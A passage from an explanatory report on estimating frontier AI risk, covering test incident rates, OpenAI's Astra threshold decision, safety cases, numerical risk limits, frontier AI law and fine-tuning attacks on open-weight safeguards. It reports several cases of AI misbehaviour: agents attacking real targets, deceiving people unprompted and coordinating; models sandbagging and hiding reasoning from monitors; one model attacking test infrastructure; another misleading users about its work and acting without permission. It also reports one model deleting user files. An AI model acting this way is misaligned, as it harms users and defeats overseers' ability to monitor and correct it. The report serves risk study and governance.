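None of these rates can stand in for the rate among ordinary users. AISI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards, and they had asked the models to hack something. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. To convert a test result into a rate for ordinary use, an analyst needs at least

*r*<sub>use</sub> = *s* × *r*<sub>test</sub> × *f*,

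where *s* is the share of sessions that resemble the test and *f* is the share of failures that get past the safeguards. Take AISI's 8%. If one session in 10,000 resembles the test and safeguards stop 99% of failures, the rate is about one in 12 million sessions. If one session in 100 resembles it and safeguards stop half, the rate is about one in 2,500. Estimating *s* requires data on total use, and estimating *f* requires tests with the safeguards on.

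The formula also leaves out failures that the test was not designed to find, so test rates are not an upper limit on harm from ordinary use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records GPT-5.6 Sol destroying customers' data during normal work. Filters designed to stop hacking might not detect an agent that deletes files its user has allowed it to edit.

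These rates are, however, direct evidence about the danger of testing. The agents targeted real people and organisations, so a developer deciding whether to run another such test can use the rates without conversion, provided the model and conditions are similar.

If a new model runs for three months without a catastrophe, the 3/*n* bound rules out only rates above 12 a year. The record of older models helps only if the new one behaves like them. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, but the earliest incident its review found dates from April 2026, so an estimate based on the first year's results would have included no break-ins. AISI likewise says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

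Newer models may also be safer. The oldest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

### What shared records would allow

If developers had to report incidents and total use in a standard form, regulators could at least compare systems. Suppose agents built on model A cause 12 incidents in 3 million hours of work, and those built on model B cause 8 in 400,000 hours. A has more incidents, but B's rate is five times A's. Without the hours, a fall in incidents could be due to less testing, as when Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Developers would also need to report whether the safeguards were on, whether the agent had internet access and what stopped it.

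Regulators could also estimate how many incidents are missing. If one investigator lists 50 incidents, another lists 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the second has found 40% of the first one's incidents. If the second also found 40% of all incidents, the true total is about 40/0.4, or 100. This method requires the lists to be independent. Two investigators who read the same newspapers will find many of the same incidents, which makes the estimate too low.

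Reporting rules need to cover near misses as well as harm. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Rules can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since the company that searches hardest will report the most. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their own report could deter developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to review a random sample of its runs, so that the number of incidents reported no longer depends on a company's willingness to search.

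Developers could use incident records to correct their risk models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lists investigations of serious incidents as a source for its risk assessments.

Refuting a claim about the failure rate takes less data than estimating the rate, and the recorded incidents are already enough to refute some claims. Suppose a developer had said before July that a test run would lead to a break-in at most once in 10 million runs. If that were true, the chance of three separate incidents in 141,006 runs would be about 1 in 2 million. If the three are counted as one event because they share the same mistake over internet access, the chance would still be only 1.4%.

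Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers also cannot claim to reliably contain the agents they test. They cannot assume that an agent will deceive people only when told to, because AISI's agents did so without instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so an analyst who models a thousand agents as a thousand independent risks now has to explain why they would not do the same.

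## How developers and regulators decide whether a risk is acceptable

Developers decide every few months whether to release a new frontier AI system, although nobody has a trusted estimate of the chance that one will cause a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found no evidence that companies had clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. Developers mostly assess what a model can do, then judge whether their safeguards are strong enough for those abilities.

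### Capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI must not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

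A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to invent a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. It might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two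 unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file, and it turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

These results show that Astra can break into well-protected software, but the first condition requires "many" such systems, and the published examples mainly concern browsers and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether Astra could also break into other targets, and it cautiously assumed that it could. This was sensible, because a false alarm causes some delay, while a missed threshold leaves a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards.

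After Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI still had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently at the same rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Filters and account monitoring should stop some of these attackers, but an analyst couldn't estimate the remaining risk without knowing how many.

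OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the 3/*n* bound, no attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 3%.

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and this evidence became weaker with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra did these things under instruction and breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards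 sufficiently minimized the risk, and released Astra on 3 September with limits on access to its most advanced hacking skills.

### What "sufficiently" and "very low" commit a developer to

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the Astra decision, for example, readers could disagree about whether a 91.5% refusal rate was sufficient or far too low, and none could prove that OpenAI had kept or broken its own rule.

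The framework also leaves the decision to the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Under another clause, which AiNews quotes, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The required level of safety can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

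A developer can also withhold a model because of how it behaves, without using a capability threshold. OpenAI withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it more often misled users about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, quotes the company's explanation. A threshold that measures only ability would have missed the problem.

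Anthropic uses short phrases to rate the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that the rating for Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated this risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 rated it "low" and judged that the model had passed one of Anthropic's weapons thresholds but not a higher one.

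These phrases show that Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 riskier than Sonnet 5, but not by how much. "Very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and the Sonnet 5 card shows that the risk can rise without a change in the label. A rating commits a developer to something only if a change in the rating triggers an action, such as extra monitoring whenever the risk is above "very low".

Developers sometimes rate a model's risk by comparing it with an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated very low in risk, and has no new worrying properties. Such comparisons save work, but, as with marginal risk, increases too small for testers to detect can add up over a series of releases. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because the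 model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises this decision. It argues that the "very low" verdict relies on tests that the model may recognise and that may not measure what they are supposed to, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Safety cases and how doubt accumulates

Developers can use a safety case to justify judging a risk acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, breaks the argument for it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

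A developer might claim that its chatbot will not materially help novices make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model gives novices little laboratory skill and that filters block most of the remaining help. A trial with volunteers would test the first part of the argument, and attempts to defeat the filters would test the second.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 makes an argument of this kind. It starts with reasons to expect that the model has no dangerous hidden goals, such as experience with earlier models. It then claims that tests found no such goals, and that the model could not have undermined those tests. A reader who doubts the last claim can see that the test results are then doubtful too. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argues about sabotage in the same way.

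Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60%.

If a developer's argument requires ten independent claims to all be true, the developer would need 99.5% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. But the claims are seldom independent. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence could be anywhere from 50%, if only one claim can fail at a time, to 95%, if a single mistake, such as a faulty test, would make all ten false together. A reader who accepts all ten figures can't narrow that range unless the developer also explains how the claims might fail together.

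Alternative arguments for the same conclusion, by contrast, raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each support it with 90% confidence, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. But the developer cannot assume that the arguments are independent, just as one cannot assume it of Butler and Finelli's separate versions of a program. If the model hides its intentions, for example, an argument from its behaviour in tests and an argument from monitoring may both fail.

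Doubt about a safety case limits how small a risk it can establish, just as doubt about the world model limits what a mathematical proof can establish. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 when the safety case is sound and 1 in 100 when it is not, 95% confidence that it is sound gives an overall chance of about 1 in 2,000.

The confidence figures are expert judgements and have the same weaknesses as any forecast that nobody can check. They are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for certifying the whole argument. If a developer is 99% confident in nine claims and 70% confident in the tenth, it should spend its next month of testing on the tenth.

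### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying this approach before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It concedes that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

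The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and stop training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. They should also attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded or punished for that text could learn to hide its plans. Because the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a developer could follow all of them and still have no safety case for release.

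Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each should have the power to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's plan. The managers' performance reviews would take safety into account. The veto would give a sceptical manager more power than an advisory committee has, although all the reviewers depend on the company for their jobs.

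By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a central system can halt any such task within 35 seconds, and all requests to the models are blocked if the system itself breaks down. Being able to stop a task quickly makes a mistaken safety case less dangerous, provided the monitors notice the problem.

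### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, its safeguards and the evidence for both. The reports will cover a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small because rivals offer something similar. thezvi considers the policy a plan and "not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Under the policy, Anthropic will only "work towards" comprehensive, public outside review.

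METR has since done such a review, spending about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to learn how fast the company's models were improving. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that they were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". When models improve faster, a safety case for today's model goes out of date sooner.

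Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (reported by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times. If a policy set its threshold at a doubling, a company could cite that range to argue that it had not clearly crossed the threshold, while a critic could cite it to argue that the company probably had. A policy should therefore specify in advance which end of an estimate's range counts.

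Readers cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

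Both companies have since agreed to longer-term reviews. Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, except to user data, legal matters and model architecture. It cannot forbid publication but can ask METR to black out certain predefined kinds of information, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

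- Training did not reward models for undermining their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case needs claims like these, and here someone other than the developer will test them. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors also lack access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such reviews and that it expects to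 deepen the reviews. An outside reviewer with limited access can still disprove a claim, but cannot credibly confirm that a company has left nothing out.

### Limits stated as probabilities

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues take both examples from official guidance.

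The two British limits could be applied even with rough estimates. Suppose an analyst can estimate an AI system's yearly risk to within a factor of ten. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would fail the upper limit even if the true risk were ten times lower, and an estimate of 1 in 10 million would pass the lower limit even if the true risk were ten times higher. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would put the system between the limits, where a regulator could demand every reasonable safeguard. The aviation limit can't be applied to AI, because no current method can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

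Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk limit fixed in advance stops a company from seeing the estimate and then deciding that the risk is tolerable after all. The limit also shows where extra safety spending would reduce risk the most. Developers can meet it with whatever safeguards work best, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

However, limiting the risk from each company would not limit the total risk. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, society would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on an expert meeting held by an Oxford research group, points out that society accepts the risk from all companies together, while discussion tends to focus on one company at a time. It describes how much risk to accept as a political question that governments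 have so far left to the developers.

The most damaging objection to numerical limits is that a company could produce whatever estimate it needs without lying. If a risk model multiplies six uncertain factors and the analyst chooses a value 30% lower for each, the total falls by 88%. Honest experts often disagree by more than 30%, so a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single choice. Developers can also distort capability tests, for instance by making little effort to draw out a model's abilities, but an outsider with access to the model can repeat those tests, whereas no one can run a similar check on a guess about how many terrorists want a weapon. A regulator could reduce the problem by supplying such figures, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that public bodies such as AISI should provide information about threats for this purpose.

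The experts at the Oxford meeting favoured defining risk tiers with numbers where the data allow it. They considered cybersecurity a good candidate because companies already report attacks, and because AI will probably cause small losses in weak systems before it causes large ones in strong systems. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so much that an estimate might have unacceptably wide error bars. The experts would define those tiers by scenarios instead, with the full disaster at the top and partial versions of it below, and use capability thresholds where that was also impossible.

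### Using a risk limit to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, uses a risk model to work out which capability would push risk above that limit, and then makes everyday decisions by testing for that capability.

Take the earlier invented model of biological attacks, in which 20 groups try each year, 5% get a workable plan and one in a thousand of those carries it out. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most 0.0005 expected attacks a year. The permitted rise in the share of groups with a workable plan is then

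0.0005 / (20 × 0.001) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The capability threshold is a model that raises novices' success at planning from 5% to more than 7.5%. If safeguards reliably prevented half of the increase, the developer could release a model that would raise it to 10% without them.

The calculation gives a reason for the threshold, but the result depends heavily on the assumed share of plans that lead to an attack. If that share were one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the permitted rise would shrink to a quarter of a percentage point. Testing is also difficult because researchers would need more than 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5%, by the formula used earlier for the laboratory trial. That is about 15 times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had.

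For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform thresholds but not determine them. A cautious developer could set the threshold well below the calculated level and revise it as evidence improves. This would still improve on a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, whose published definition does not state how much harm should remain possible once safeguards are in place.

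### What the law requires

By December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI required developers to assess catastrophic risk but set no maximum probability for it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, must estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is, but they can give the estimate in words. They must also define risk tiers in advance, based at least partly on capabilities, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They generally need independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they cannot find qualified evaluators. OpenAI has promised to consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

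California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, it requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, along with summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. The law does not require a numerical estimate of risk or an independent audit. New York's amended act, which closely follows California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also passed a frontier AI law in 2026.

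California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so the framework's wording matters legally. The state could much more easily show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to minimise it "sufficiently". Companies can also leave their most ambitious promises out of the document they publish to comply with the law. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under California and EU law. That framework covers released models, but internal models only in some cases. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that the company's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. The incidents of July 2026 all happened in tests, before or apart from any release, so a legal framework that concentrates on released models leaves out a setting where serious failures have already occurred.

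Governments disagree about whether to go further. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop shared standards, not impose requirements. In the United States, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would also create federal rules, but it would override significant parts of state law. Critics say it would also make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

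## Tests made before a model's weights are published

The developer of a closed system can filter requests, ban suspicious accounts, and withdraw the system if something goes wrong. It loses this control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers. Before publishing, the developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who removes its safeguards and trains it to be more dangerous.

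### Safeguards that users can remove

Users can delete a filter that comes with the weights. They can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. Most models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals too.

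The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can delete all the copies.

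An analyst estimating the harm from published weights cannot count on safeguards to reduce it. Even an estimate that assumes no safeguards may be too low, because attackers can improve the model by training it for their own purposes.

Few criminals know how to remove a model's safeguards, but they may not need to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove them and republish the model for ordinary users to download. The framework, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do.

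### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could continue its training.

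The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-120b for answering requests it had learned to refuse. This brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with the help of a web browser, and another at hacking. They did not try to make the model better at improving AI systems, because they thought it was far from dangerous in that area.

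OpenAI compared the modified versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what people could already download.

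The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would therefore not have shown how well the model could answer the questions.

The modified model did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests and one point better on the fourth. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The modified model was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one of the others did about as well as the released gpt-oss without a browser.

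Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. Most of the original model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

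Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live network would probably be noticed long before reaching that number.

The team concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because an attacker could also make those models more dangerous by fine-tuning them or giving them the same tools, which the team did not do.

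However, the estimate of what gpt-oss can do in absolute terms may be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and included no examples of unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools and did not teach it the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error several points wide.

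A score close to o3's does not show that the absolute risk is low. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold, but o3 had already matched the virologists on a test, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts associated with a fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic.

### How small increases add up

OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more than in its previous releases because it could not intervene after publishing the weights. The argument for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if people can already download an equally capable one.

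But the comparison changes with every release. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the yearly chance of a large attack by no more than 10%. The table shows the earlier example of ten such releases in a row, starting from an invented chance of 10 in 10,000.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise from the latest release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 in 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
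| 5 | 16 in 10,000 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 21 in 10,000 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 26 in 10,000 | 10% | 159% |

Every release passes the marginal test, although the risk has more than doubled by the eighth release. A fixed limit of 20 in 10,000 would have stopped that one. The releases may also come from ten different developers, each of which can truthfully say it added very little risk.

Wallace and colleagues concede this flaw. They warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to High or Critical levels even if no single release is a clear step up. They say developers should therefore consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time.

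Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If a test cannot reliably detect differences smaller than three points, ten successive models that each score two points higher than the last will all seem to add nothing, even though together they raise the score by 20 points. Testers can avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed older model as well as with the latest one.

A closed model is also a poor baseline for marginal risk. OpenAI can ban someone who misuses o3, so an open model with the same abilities would still make misuse easier. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed models. But as closed models improve, an open model could meet that condition and still be very dangerous.

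### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers may be able to reduce the absolute risk by making sure a model never learns certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. A program searched each document for suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

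The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

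The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models strongly resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (updates to their weights). Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

The attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. Attacking a larger model would cost more, but the result does not show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should specify the attacker's skills, money and time before they test a model. Otherwise two developers can both claim to have tested the worst case even though one assumed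 a far weaker attacker.

Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models could use it. They note that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model's help, although the model might still explain it to a novice. Adding a defence that scrambles the models' internal processing of dangerous topics prevented them from using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and added text.

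OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without halving those sources. A model can probably learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, so a developer may have to remove nearly all of them.

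Nobody has shown that strict filtering works as well in the largest models, which may be better at inferring the missing facts from what remains. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The biology tests measured factual knowledge, so they do not show how much filtering would reduce a model's practical help to an attacker.

### Making weights resist modification

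Researchers have also tried to train models so that fine-tuning cannot easily remove their safeguards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and searched for the most effective settings. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests.

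At least one kind of modification pushed every model's score above 0.74 without reducing its result on a test of general ability by more than a tenth. The special defences did not prevent this. High scores show that a model complies with harmful requests, but not that its answers would enable someone to carry out an attack.

The designers of such defences often report much greater resistance than other researchers find. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. This is a reason to be cautious about the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. They have published those models, so other researchers can now try to break the defence in fewer steps.

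Even a much stronger defence might not protect the public for long. If it raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $100 to $100,000, few lone criminals would pay. But if one group paid and published the modified model, and 1,000 people downloaded it, the cost would work out to $100 per download. Such a defence is most useful if it makes the attack too expensive for anyone likely to share the modified model.

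Tse and colleagues mention that a developer could also train a model so that certain abilities sit in separate parts, then leave those parts out of the published weights. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only on a small scale.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Tests of today's closed models give some warning of what people will soon be able to download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

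Estimates of the gap in hacking are similar or somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap had started to widen.

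Open models may lag closed ones by more than Epoch's general estimate of four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may reduce the models' performance and exaggerate the gap.

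OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and limited access to its hacking skills. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model with the same skills would appear between January and April 2027, without those limits. Defenders would have until then to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. This estimate is rough, because the lag may be longer for the hardest tasks and a developer may decide not to publish a model that dangerous.

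### What developers and governments tested

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Six developers mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile fine-tuning. None reported training a model to resist modification. Some developers may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

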